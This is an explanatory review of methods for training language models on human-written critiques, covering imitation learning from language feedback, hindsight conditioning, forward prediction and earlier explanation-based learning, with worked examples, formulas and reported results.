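# Training language models on human written critiques: revision, imitation and hindsight conditioning

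## What a written critique is and the training methods it is compared with

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict huge amounts of existing writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of this adjustment depends on people judging the model's outputs. They can score an output, pick the better of two, write a better one themselves, or write a critique that describes in ordinary words what went wrong. Training on written critiques uses these comments to change the model, so that its later outputs improve without further comments.

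A critique is free-form text that someone writes about one output to point out what is wrong with it or how to fix it. "Feedback" is a broader term that also covers scores, labels and computer error messages.

Researchers turned to critiques because the usual training signals seemed to carry too little information. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, argue that a choice between two outputs conveys only limited information about what people want. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place written feedback between a single bit per attempt, which is cheap to collect but carries almost no information, and a complete worked answer, which is informative but expensive. It is harder to establish whether models learn more from the additional information in a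 critique.

### A function that sums too much

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, illustrate their method with a small programming task. The model has to write a Python function that adds up every other element of a list, starting with the first. Its first output, the draft, is this:

```python
def sum_every_other(lst):
    return sum(lst)
```

Given the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the draft returns 10. The right answer is 1 + 3 = 4. A human annotator writes that the code "attempts to sum every element instead of every other one", and recommends "slicing lst using increment 2 before taking the sum". A second model, the refiner, reads the task, the draft and this critique, and writes a revision (many papers call it a refinement):

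```python
def sum_every_other(lst):
    return sum(lst[::2])
```

The expression `lst[::2]` selects every second element, so the revision returns 4 and passes its tests. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the original model on revisions like this one, a procedure they call imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

The annotator could have given other kinds of feedback on the same draft:

| Kind of feedback | What it amounts to here |
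|---|---|
| Score | 0, since the program fails its tests |
| Preference label | Program B is better than program A |
| Demonstration | A correct program, from scratch |
| Critique | It sums every element; slice with a step of two |

### Learning from targets, scores and comparisons

Each of the first three rows of the table has a standard training method, and critique methods borrow from all three. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces the output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

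*Supervised fine-tuning* needs a target output $y^*$ for each prompt and raises the probability of that target. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_t$ is the target's $t$-th token and $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Every token of the target therefore gets its own push. The formula is the same whether a person wrote the target or a refiner did, which is why a critique can feed into ordinary fine-tuning by way of a revision.

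A *reward* $R(x, y)$ is a number for how good an output is. Code makes this easy, because a program that passes its unit tests earns 1 and any other earns 0. Nobody has such a test for a summary or a piece of advice, so developers collect *preference pairs* instead. Each one consists of a prompt, a better output $y^+$ and a worse output $y^-$. From many such pairs they train a *reward model* $r$, which gives any single output a score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model,

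$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores are each preferred half the time, and an output that scores two points higher than another is preferred about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) puts these pieces together. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the policy by sampling outputs and rating them with the reward model. The last step maximises

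$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this step. The *KL divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as $p$ puts weight on outputs that $q$ considers unlikely. The penalty matters because a reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy that strays far enough will find outputs that score well and read badly.

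*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO scores a response by the policy's probability for it relative to the reference model's. The formula doesn't take written comments as input, so anyone who wants to use DPO on critiques must first turn them into preference pairs.

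*Best-of-N sampling* draws N outputs from a model, scores each one and returns the best, without changing the model's weights. This takes N times the compute of a single answer. Scheurer and colleagues, for instance, draw 64 summaries and use a reward model to pick one.

A score of 0 for `sum(lst)` applies to the whole program, including the correct first line. Training must compare many attempts to identify which tokens caused the failure. A preference label can be more or less informative than this score, depending on the pair. It nearly identifies the fault when the two programs differ only in the slice, but leaves the reason for the preference unclear when they share only a function name.

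### What a critique can contain

The simplest critique is "this is wrong", which gives a model no more information than a failed test. More detailed critiques locate the fault, and some also give the fix. The annotator's comment on the summing function does both. *LLF-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for systems that learn from language feedback, divides feedback into three kinds: a reward put into words, an explanation of why a past action was good or bad, and a suggestion of what to do or avoid next. The annotator's comment includes both an explanation of what was wrong and a suggestion of what to do instead.

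The differences can be large. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning and asked it to revise its answers to the training questions it had failed on all four attempts, about 29% of the total. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model corrected its answers to 7.05% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.88%). With a step-by-step evaluation of its reasoning, written by another model, it corrected 55.37%. Knowing the right answer apparently helps little when a model cannot tell which step was wrong. However, a step-by-step evaluation may also reveal part of the correct working, so the last figure may reflect help with fixing the error as well as finding it.

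Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *CriticGEC*, which tests models on correcting Chinese grammar. They trained one model as a critic and showed a second model either the critic's full comments or only its verdict, which read "Incorrect; please try again" when the critic found a fault. They measured performance with F0.5, which combines the share of edits that were right with the share of errors caught and gives more weight to the first. The second model scored 19.03 without a critic, 18.50 with only the verdict, and 46.44 with full comments. Both conditions used the same critic, so the gain came from what the comments added to the verdict.

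The size of that gain depends on what the model already knows. When Chang and colleagues used a reviser already trained in grammar correction, full comments raised the score only from 52.48 to 54.46. Detailed comments can also lower the score. With comments from a general-purpose model without special training, the untrained reviser scored 15.87, below its score with no critic. Both studies used critiques written by models, and these comparisons measured revision with the critique in view, which is easier than learning a lasting lesson from it.

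Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps, each with $|S|$ candidates, and only one sequence is correct. A learner told only that its solution is wrong may have to try on the order of $|S|^L$ sequences. If each critique locates the first error, the learner can fix one step at a time, in about $|S| \times L$ attempts. If the critique also supplies the correction, about $L$ attempts are enough. For five steps with ten candidates each, the three cases take about 100,000, 50 and 5 attempts, respectively. The argument assumes that every critique is correct and that the learner gets a new one after each attempt, whereas human annotators often write only one per draft.

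A critique differs from a demonstration, which is a good output that someone writes as a target. Scheurer and colleagues collected both, along with preference labels, from the same annotators. For each Reddit post, an annotator chose between two model-written summaries, named the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The comment makes sense only alongside the third summary, so it addresses a mistake the model actually makes, whereas the ideal summary would be equally useful whatever the model had written.

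Critiques may also take less work to write than repairs. Chen and colleagues assume so for code, since a repair can involve restructuring the program, reading documentation and testing. Their evidence does not show how large the difference is. The first version of the study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), reports an average of 27 minutes and $23 per example, but the annotators wrote both a critique and a repaired program for each one.

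A critique also differs from an explanation of a correct label. For example, an annotator might mark two sentences as contradictory and add that a man cannot be asleep and running at once. This explanation gives the reason for a right answer and can be written even if no model has attempted the question, whereas a critique needs a draft to comment on.

### Four places to put a critique

Every method that trains on critiques faces the problem that the critique is available during training but not when someone uses the model. In the running example, the refiner samples from $\pi(y \mid x, \text{draft}, \text{critique})$, while a user who enters the task gets a sample from $\pi(y \mid x)$. Improving the first does not automatically improve the second. Song and colleagues tested this by applying ordinary reinforcement learning to two-turn exchanges, in which the model answers, receives feedback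 and answers again. The second answers improved, but the first answers hardly did. The main measure is therefore *first-attempt accuracy*, how often the trained model's first output is right with no feedback available. A deployed system can still get some feedback by running its code and reading the error message, but a human annotator is rarely available.

The methods differ in where they put the critique during training, and so in how they get by without it later.

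**A critique can serve as context for a revision.** The refiner reads the critique and writes a better output, and training teaches the policy to produce that output from the prompt alone. In the summing example, the policy learns to write `sum(lst[::2])` without seeing the comment about slicing. ILF works this way, and Critique-GRPO uses such revisions in reinforcement learning.

**Hindsight conditioning** keeps the critique in the training input, next to the output it describes. The policy learns to write `sum(lst)` when the feedback is "sums every element", and the sliced version when the feedback is praise. After training, the user's prompt is accompanied by a request for work that merits praise. The policy can learn from bad drafts as well as good ones.

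**A critique can be converted into a label or reward.** A person or a model reduces it to a form that standard methods accept, such as a preference pair made from the revision and the draft, or a score. The critique's wording is then no longer part of the training signal. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much they compress language, from conditioning on the full critique to using a single preference. This ordering describes what the training signal keeps, which can differ from what the model learns. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with the whole critique in its input may learn to ignore it.

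**The critique can serve as text to predict.** The policy reads the task and the draft and learns to write the critique, with a loss of the form $-\log \pi(\text{critique} \mid x, \text{draft})$. Song and colleagues add this objective to the reward. They reason that a failed attempt, which would otherwise yield only a zero reward, then provides a training signal at every token of the critique. An earlier system, *LETI*, similarly uses error messages from a Python interpreter, fine-tuning on the instruction, the program and the resulting message as one continuous text. It also puts a "correct" or "buggy" marker at the front, as in hindsight conditioning.

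## Learning from explanations and dialogue feedback before large language models

Most models of the late 2010s couldn't read a comment and act on it, as the refiner in the summing example does with the comment about slicing. They were small networks trained for one task, with no general ability to follow an English sentence. Researchers who wanted to teach with words first had to turn them into something the model could use, such as a rule, a prediction target or a reward. Most of the work described here dates from 2016 to 2021. Some of it used feedback on a model's own answers, and much of it used explanations of correct labels.

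### Turning explanations into rules

The most literal approach uses a *semantic parser* to translate each sentence into a small program. For example, "The subject contains the word postdoc" becomes a test that a computer can run on any email. *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2017) used such tests to teach a classifier seven kinds of email, including meeting requests, reminders and policy announcements. Crowdworkers wrote the study's 1,030 emails and 235 statements explaining the seven kinds as if to a machine. Each parsed statement becomes a feature with a value of 1 or 0 for every email, and the classifier learns a weight for each feature.

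A sentence usually has several possible parses, and nobody had labelled the correct ones. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that a correct parse is more likely than a wrong one to help classify the emails. Training alternates between estimating which statements hold for which emails and updating the parser and the classifier to match these estimates. The first step favours estimates that fit both the parser and the known labels. Training therefore disfavours a misreading such as "the attachment contains the word 'usually'", because it doesn't help classify the emails.

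With ten labelled examples, this method reached an average F1 of 0.598. F1 gives equal weight to the share of selected emails that were correct and the share of correct emails that the classifier found. A classifier that used only the emails' words and word pairs reached 0.487. A stronger baseline that also used the statements, but only those that mentioned specific keywords, reached 0.522. The full parser therefore added about 0.08 over simple keyword rules.

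The main limit was the parser's vocabulary. The parser could not translate about a quarter of the statements, such as "These emails are from weird addresses", so the system ignored them. Each new subject would also need its own predicates and trigger words. The parser dropped words like "usually" too. A year later, the same researchers treated "usually" and "always" as statements about probability, and trained classifiers without any labelled examples (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018, *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*).

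Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, put parsed explanations to a different use. In their system, BabbleLabble, each explanation becomes a *labelling function*, a rule that marks an example as true or false or abstains. In one task, annotators judged whether a sentence presents two people as spouses. One annotator answered yes "because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". The system handles such an explanation in four steps:

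1. A parser with 200 hand-written rule templates produces every reading it can find.
2. Filters throw out readings that mislabel the annotator's own example, give every example the same label, or duplicate another reading.
3. The remaining functions vote on thousands of unlabelled sentences. A statistical model estimates each function's accuracy from its agreements and conflicts with the others, and weights its votes accordingly.
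4. An ordinary classifier trains on the resulting labels, and can pick up cues that no explanation mentioned.

The filters mattered far more than the quality of the parser. In the spouse task, only 10% of the 156 initial readings were correct, compared with 84% of the 19 that passed the filters. Across three tasks, the average F1 (out of 100) was 31.2 without the filters and 46.6 with them. Perfect parses made by hand raised it only to 46.8.

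Thirty explanations took about as long to collect as 60 labels. In the spouse task they gave an F1 of 50.1, while 3,000 labels gave 41.8 and 10,000 gave 55.0. The advantage was much smaller in the protein task, where 30 explanations roughly matched 150 labels. Unlike a single label, an explanation could be turned into a function that labelled other text, so part of the gain came from about 22,000 unlabelled spouse sentences that the comparison classifier never used.

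These results are weaker evidence about freely written comments. Hancock and colleagues showed annotators the predicates that the grammar supported, with examples. For a task about chemicals and diseases, the "explanations" were existing Python rules translated into English. Even so, most parsing failures came from unexpected wording, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" where the parser expected "X comes before Y".

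By 2021, researchers had begun to replace the grammars. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) produced the labelling functions with a text-to-text transformer, a neural network that reads one text and writes another. Researchers returned to the broader approach of turning comments into labels for ordinary training once large language models could replace the parser without needing a grammar.

### Explanations as text to write or read

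A neural network can also read or write explanations as plain text. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provided the data that made large tests of this possible. It builds on SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers explained each label. For example, an adult who "holds a stick" cannot be walking away empty-handed, because holding a stick means using one's hands.

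One motive was to discourage shortcuts. A model that sees only the second sentence of each pair can guess 67% of the labels, since words like "nobody" and "sleeping" tend to signal a contradiction. The explanations are much harder to guess this way. On the first 100 test pairs, a network limited to the second sentence got 66 labels right but fewer than seven explanations.

Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label and write the explanation together, with the loss

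$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

Writing explanations did not improve the network's labels. Accuracy averaged 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without, though it should have risen if writing explanations taught the network about the task. Among the first 100 test pairs, only about 35% of the explanations for correctly labeled pairs were correct. The network could apparently learn to produce plausible explanations without using them to choose labels.

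A second design made the label depend on the explanation. One network wrote an explanation, and another chose the label from that explanation alone. The better version wrote correct explanations for about 64% of the pairs, but label accuracy fell to 81.71%. The second network worked well with human explanations, choosing the right label 96.83% of the time. However, human explanations nearly always give away the label, so a model that receives them at test time is mostly being given the answer.

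Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, tried to work out why results like these were so mixed. They knew of no study in which training a model to write free-text explanations had improved its accuracy on the task. They proposed giving the model explanations to read, but only ones that people had written for other examples. For a new input $x$, a retriever finds relevant explanations $e$ in the training data, and the classifier averages its predictions over them:

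$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x).$$

The method worked very well on an artificial task. Each example was a row of 20 numbers, and the label depended on whether one number appeared more often than another. The first two numbers determined which pair to count, and the explanations listed the candidate pairs. With 5,000 explained examples, accuracy exceeded 98%, about 37 percentage points above the same model without explanations. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, the model reached only 87%.

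On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, the method brought no statistically significant gain at any training size. With all the e-SNLI data, accuracy was 91.41% with retrieval and 91.06% without. The other two datasets each had human explanations for only about 200 examples, which might account for the result there. But e-SNLI had more than 549,000 explanations, so a shortage of explanations cannot be the whole reason.

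Hase and Bansal list six conditions for success. The explanation must give the model information it could not infer as well from the input alone, it must be relevant to other examples, and the model must be able to interpret it. The other three conditions concern how the retriever finds explanations and how well the two networks work before joint training. Hase and Bansal could not say which condition failed on the real data.

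In one experiment, Hase and Bansal shortened the explanation to just the two numbers that the model should count, and accuracy stayed near 75%. The result shows how little they could assume about the model's ability to interpret an explanation. A person would take the two numbers as an instruction, but to the network they were just two more numbers at the end of the row. Hase and Bansal expected larger models to need explanations less because they know more, but to use them better because they read better.

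### Learning to predict the teacher's reply

Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, studied feedback that responds to what a model has done, unlike explanations of labels. In his simplest setting, a program plays the teacher. It tells a short story in which Mary travels to the kitchen, then asks where Mary is. If the learner answers "bedroom", the teacher might reply "No, the answer is kitchen". Weston's method, *forward prediction*, trains the learner to predict this reply.

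The learner is a *memory network*, which compares the question with each sentence of the story and builds a vector $u$ from the relevant ones. It then takes the following steps.

The network compares the vector $Ay_i$ of each candidate answer $y_i$ with $u$ and gives each candidate a weight $p_i$. The weights add up to one. In ordinary use, the network would stop here and return the answer with the highest weight.

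**Mark the answer that the learner gave.** The network computes

$$o = \sum_i p_i\, A y_i + p_a\, \beta,$$

where $a$ is the answer given in the dialogue and $\beta$ is a learned vector that serves as a marker. The amount of $\beta$ in $o$ equals the weight that the network put on that answer.

To predict the teacher's reply, the network combines $o$ with $u$ and scores a list of possible replies. It learns to give the teacher's actual reply a high probability.

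After training, Weston removes the extra layers that predict replies, and the rest of the network answers questions using the weights $p_i$.

This can teach the right answers without any reward because predicting the reply requires them. Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a weight of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.05. Then $o$ contains a lot of $\beta$ if the learner said "kitchen" and very little if the learner said "bedroom", so the later layers can learn to predict "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second. If all the candidates had equal weights, $o$ would contain the same amount of $\beta$ in both cases, and the network could not tell them apart in this way. Training to predict replies therefore pushes weight towards the true answer. When the teacher's reply names the right answer, the first part of $o$ also helps, because it contains the vector of whichever answer the network favours.

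The network receives no signal that "yes" is better than "no". The weights probably help, because a network can put nearly all of its weight on one right answer but not on every wrong one.

Weston generated the learner's answers in advance, with 50%, 10% or 1% of them correct. The table gives the accuracy of forward prediction after training on 1,000 questions with each kind of feedback.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | 50% right | 10% right | 1% right |
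|---|---|---|---|
| "No" in various wordings | 93 | 54 | 30 |
| A hint, such as "No, they are downstairs" | 97 | 99 | 66 |
| The fact in the story that settles the question | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| The right answer | 99 | 96 | 99 |

When only 1% of the answers were right, the network learned little from being told only whether an answer was right. It scored 66% with hints, and learned the task almost completely when the teacher gave the deciding fact or the right answer. The last row is close to ordinary supervised learning, because the teacher gives the answer. The hints are better evidence for the value of verbal feedback, since they only narrow the choice. When the teacher gave corrections but no rewards, forward prediction still scored 98% to 100%. A method that copied only rewarded answers had nothing to copy and scored 20% to 29%.

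The setting was very simple, with scripted feedback, a fixed list of answers and evenly spread wrong answers. When Weston made half of the wrong answers "bathroom", accuracy with only right-or-wrong feedback fell from 93% to 68%.

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, tested the method on comments from real people. They first trained a network on 1,000 questions about films, and it reached 33.3% accuracy. The network then answered 10,000 more questions, and crowdworkers who could see the right answers wrote a short response to each of the network's answers. One worker wrote, "Remember the question asked for a genre not name." Forward prediction on these comments, combined with imitation of the original 1,000 answers, raised accuracy to 43.1%. Supervised training on 5,000 questions with known answers gave 42.9%, so the 10,000 comments helped about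 as much as 4,000 extra labelled questions.

Li and colleagues also replaced the workers' comments with scripted ones. The same combined training reached 38.2% when the comments only marked answers right or wrong, and 47.3% when they gave the right answer after every wrong one. The result with the workers' comments fell between the two, so they were more useful for training than right-or-wrong marks alone, although some of that advantage came from comments that contained the answer.

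Li and colleagues found that forward prediction could be unstable when a network learned from its own answers over several rounds. In one simulated task, its accuracy over six rounds was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the network was nearly always right, the teacher nearly always said "yes", and the network could predict that reply without being able to answer the question. Its answers then got worse, which brought back the varied feedback it needed to recover. Training equally on the different kinds of reply prevented the collapse, as did having the network answer at random half the time.

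The idea returned in 2026, when Song and colleagues added the prediction of critiques to reinforcement learning as an extra loss.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) also drew on forward prediction, using it in a "self-feeding chatbot" that collected its own training data. While it talks, the chatbot estimates how satisfied the user is. If the conversation seems to be going well, the user's messages become new examples to imitate. If the chatbot seems to have made a mistake, it asks the user what it should have said and trains to predict the answer. This improved its performance on PersonaChat, a small-talk dataset with about 131,000 training examples, whether it started with a small part of the data or all of it. But the chatbot picked its replies from a list of candidates, so user feedback could help it choose a better reply but could not teach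 it to write one.

### Rewarding phrases and repairing outputs

Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, applied written feedback to a model that captioned photographs. Crowdworkers corrected the model's mistakes one at a time. If a caption mentioned a cat on a sidewalk, a worker might write, "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat." The workers also marked the faulty phrase, named the type of mistake and supplied a corrected phrase. Ling and Fidler collected this detailed feedback on about 4,200 captions.

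Ling and Fidler wanted to use the comments in reinforcement learning, but the model keeps producing new captions, and a comment on an old caption doesn't directly score a new one. They therefore trained a second network to read a new caption alongside the old comment and classify each phrase as correct, wrong or not relevant. Given the comment about the dog, "a dog" is correct, "a cat" is wrong, and "on a sidewalk" is not relevant. The reward for each phrase is a score for the whole caption plus a constant times 1, −1 or 0 for these three labels, so the model can learn which part of the caption was wrong.

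The second network judged 74.66% of phrases correctly in held-out data. On a weighted score of word overlap with human captions, the captioning model reached 107.67 with four reference captions per image plus the feedback, and 106.55 with five reference captions and no feedback. The gain is small, but Ling and Fidler kept the amount of human input roughly equal, so it suggests that a comment on a mistake can help slightly more than another good example. The gain can't be attributed to the written comments alone, because the second network also learned from the marked phrases and corrections. Later work with language models again used critiques to reward parts of an output.

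Other researchers used feedback to fix the output at hand. In text-to-SQL, a parser turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language of many databases. In *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary and colleagues (2020) let the user describe what was wrong with a query and trained a model to correct it. This model did much the same job as a refiner. They deliberately left the original parser unchanged, so a user who later asked the same question would get the same faulty query. Lasting corrections would have required training the original parser on the corrected queries. An earlier paper, *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2019), did train the parser itself, using corrections that began with phrases like "no, what I really meant was".

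## The draft, critique, revise and fine-tune procedure

Elgohary and colleagues corrected faulty database queries but left the parser that wrote them unchanged. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) adds a training step, in which a model learns from the corrected outputs. In pseudocode:

```text
repeat for each round:
    data = empty list
    for each prompt x:
        draft     = sample from policy, given x
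        critique  = a person's comment on the draft
        revisions = N samples from refiner, given x, draft, critique
        best      = the revision with the highest selection score
        add (x, best) to data
    policy = fine-tune policy on data
```

Only the prompt and the chosen revision enter the training data, so the policy can't learn to depend on the draft or the critique. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the revision as the target $y^*$. Chen and colleagues derive this loss as an approximation to learning from a reward.

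The details depend on whether a computer can check the output. For code, the researchers used unit tests to determine which drafts needed a critique and which revisions to keep. Summaries have no such test, so the researchers assumed that every draft could be improved and used a model to choose among the revisions.

| | Summaries, 2022 | Summaries, 2023 | Code, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | Two of the researchers | Hired annotators | Hired annotators |
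| Critiques used for revisions | 100 | 5,000 | 128 |
| Refiner | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | CodeGen, fine-tuned on 44 repairs |
| Revisions per draft | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Selection score | Similarity to the critique | Model's judgement that the critique was followed | Unit tests |
| Model trained | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | CodeGen (6.1 billion parameters) |

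The 2024 journal version brought the summary and code experiments together under one general algorithm and added tests with other refiners.

### From 100 critiques to 5,000

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, first tried the procedure on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a woman suspected that her boyfriend had lied about visiting an old flame. The draft summary was only a question about whether she should raise this with her "committed" boyfriend. The critic asked for "committed" to be removed and several details to be added, including that the visit happened early in the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied before. The chosen revision included all three.

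The researchers picked each revision with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They kept the revision whose vector was most similar to the critique's. This is reasonable when a critique lists what the text should contain, as this one did, but less so when a critique only describes what is wrong.

After fine-tuning on 100 revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that beat the Reddit users' own in 51.0% of comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 100 drafts instead won 44.0%, and the instruction-tuned model that had written the drafts won 35.0%. A hundred comments had apparently brought the model to human level, but the test covered only 100 posts, one of the researchers judged all the summaries, and the standard error was 5 points. The Reddit users' summaries were also a weak standard. When annotators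 later wrote careful summaries of such posts, evaluators preferred them 72% of the time.

The larger study did not reproduce the result. Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators in 2023 and used their careful summaries as the standard. With 100 critiques, ILF won only 19.6% of comparisons with them, the same as fine-tuning on the drafts and less than the 22.5% of the untuned instruction model. It is hard to say why, because so much had changed between the studies. For example, critics in 2022 had to say how to improve the summary, while the 2023 annotators could write anything about its most important flaw. The embedding method also stopped working. Its choices beat a randomly chosen revision only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance.

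Scheurer and colleagues therefore replaced it with a question to the instruction-tuned model: does the new summary incorporate the feedback? The selection score is

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})},$$

averaged over five wordings of the question. The revision with the highest score beat a random one 56.0% of the time. Simply taking the longest revision did better, at 65.0%. Missing content was the complaint in 77% of the critiques, so it is not surprising that longer revisions had an advantage. Part of what ILF taught may have been to fit more into the 48 tokens allowed.

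The main comparison used 5,000 posts for training and 698 for testing. Evaluators ranked the summaries from each method alongside a human one. Scheurer and colleagues later repeated two of the comparisons in a second evaluation with a different set of competitors. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the human summaries, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

| Fine-tuning data | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
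|---|---|---|
| Revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Drafts | 27.3% | not included |
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 22.5% | not included |

ILF came first in both evaluations, leading training on human summaries by 2.4 points in the first and 0.6 in the second. The first lead is only about 1.4 times the standard error of either method's result, and the second is well below it, so chance could explain both. The results suggest that training on revisions works about as well as training on human summaries, but do not establish that it works better. The comparison may understate ILF's performance, because the researchers tuned the training settings on human summaries and then reused them for the revisions.

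The table also helps separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of fine-tuning. ILF scored 8.8 points higher than the instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning on uncorrected drafts accounted for 4.8 of those points, and the revisions added the other 4.0. Not all of that 4.0 is due to the critiques, because a model can also improve a summary when simply asked for a better one.

The summary experiments did not quite follow the algorithm. OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune the instruction-tuned model, so the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-3 instead. The critiques therefore described the mistakes of a different model from the one being trained. This matters because one argument for critiques is that they address the model's own errors.

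### More rounds and other variants

The outer loop of the algorithm collects new critiques on the updated policy's drafts. Scheurer and colleagues tried this with 100 critiques per round. After two rounds, the policy won 53.2% of comparisons against a model trained on two successive batches of 100 first-round revisions. But it won only 49.4% against a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on 200 first-round revisions at once, and a three-round policy won 50.9% against the equivalent model with 300.

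The researchers suspected that each new round made the policy forget what it had learned in earlier ones, so they pooled the revisions from all three rounds and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them from scratch. This model had a 55.6% win rate against the one trained on 300 first-round revisions. That supports their suspicion, but pooling two rounds gave only 48.9%, which they could not explain. With standard errors of 1.9 points and so few critiques per round, the experiments don't show whether repeating the procedure helps.

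Another variant includes the critique in the training target, so the model learns to read a post and a draft, then write a critique followed by a revision. Scheurer and colleagues hoped that writing the critique would help, as reasoning before an answer does. The model's win rate in the second evaluation was only 26.1%, almost 10 points below ordinary ILF. Its task was harder because it had to find the fault as well as fix it, and it needed another model's draft to start from.

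Later researchers have kept revision with feedback but replaced the imitation step. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge model comments on each attempt and the policy tries again with the comment in its prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to do well without the comment.

### Seventy-eight programs

The code experiment follows the algorithm more closely, because the same model, CodeGen, wrote the drafts and was fine-tuned. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners, each with a reference program and three unit tests. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 programs per task. On about a third of the tasks, none of the 30 passed, and they used only such tasks for training.

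Annotators looked at several failing programs for a task and picked one that seemed easy to fix. They wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it, without writing out whole lines of code. They then repaired the program with as few edits as possible. Chen and colleagues kept an example only if the repair passed the tests, the critique was correct, and the repair stayed close to the original program.

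With one worked example in its prompt, only 2% of CodeGen's revisions passed. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of it as a refiner on 44 tasks, with the task, draft and critique as input and the human repair as the target. On 128 other tasks, 19% of the refiner's revisions passed. With 30 revisions per task, it solved 78 of the 128 tasks at least once. The training set for the final policy consisted of one passing revision for each of these 78 tasks.

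Chen and colleagues tested the policy on 100 further tasks and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate for a task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For $k = 1$ this is $c/n$, the first-attempt accuracy. A model that gets 3 of 30 samples right has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 72%. The fine-tuned models in the table all trained on the same number of programs or fewer, drawn from the same pool of tasks.

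| Fine-tuning data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP reference programs | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions by fine-tuned CodeGen (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Revisions by GPT-3.5 (ILF) | 34% | 68% |
| Revisions by GPT-4 (ILF) | 32% | 65% |

The journal version's main result is that ILF raises pass@1 from 22% to 36%. The 22% is the score of the model fine-tuned on reference programs, which did worse than the original model with no fine-tuning (26%). ILF's gain over the original model is 10 percentage points.

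That is still a large gain from 78 examples, but the method took more human work than writing 78 critiques. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques, 44 for training the refiner and 78 for the successful revisions. Annotators had to critique another 50 tasks, on which every revision failed, bringing the total to 172. Training the refiner also used 44 human repairs. These helped but were not essential, since GPT-3.5, used as the refiner with only two worked examples in its prompt, came within two points of the best result.

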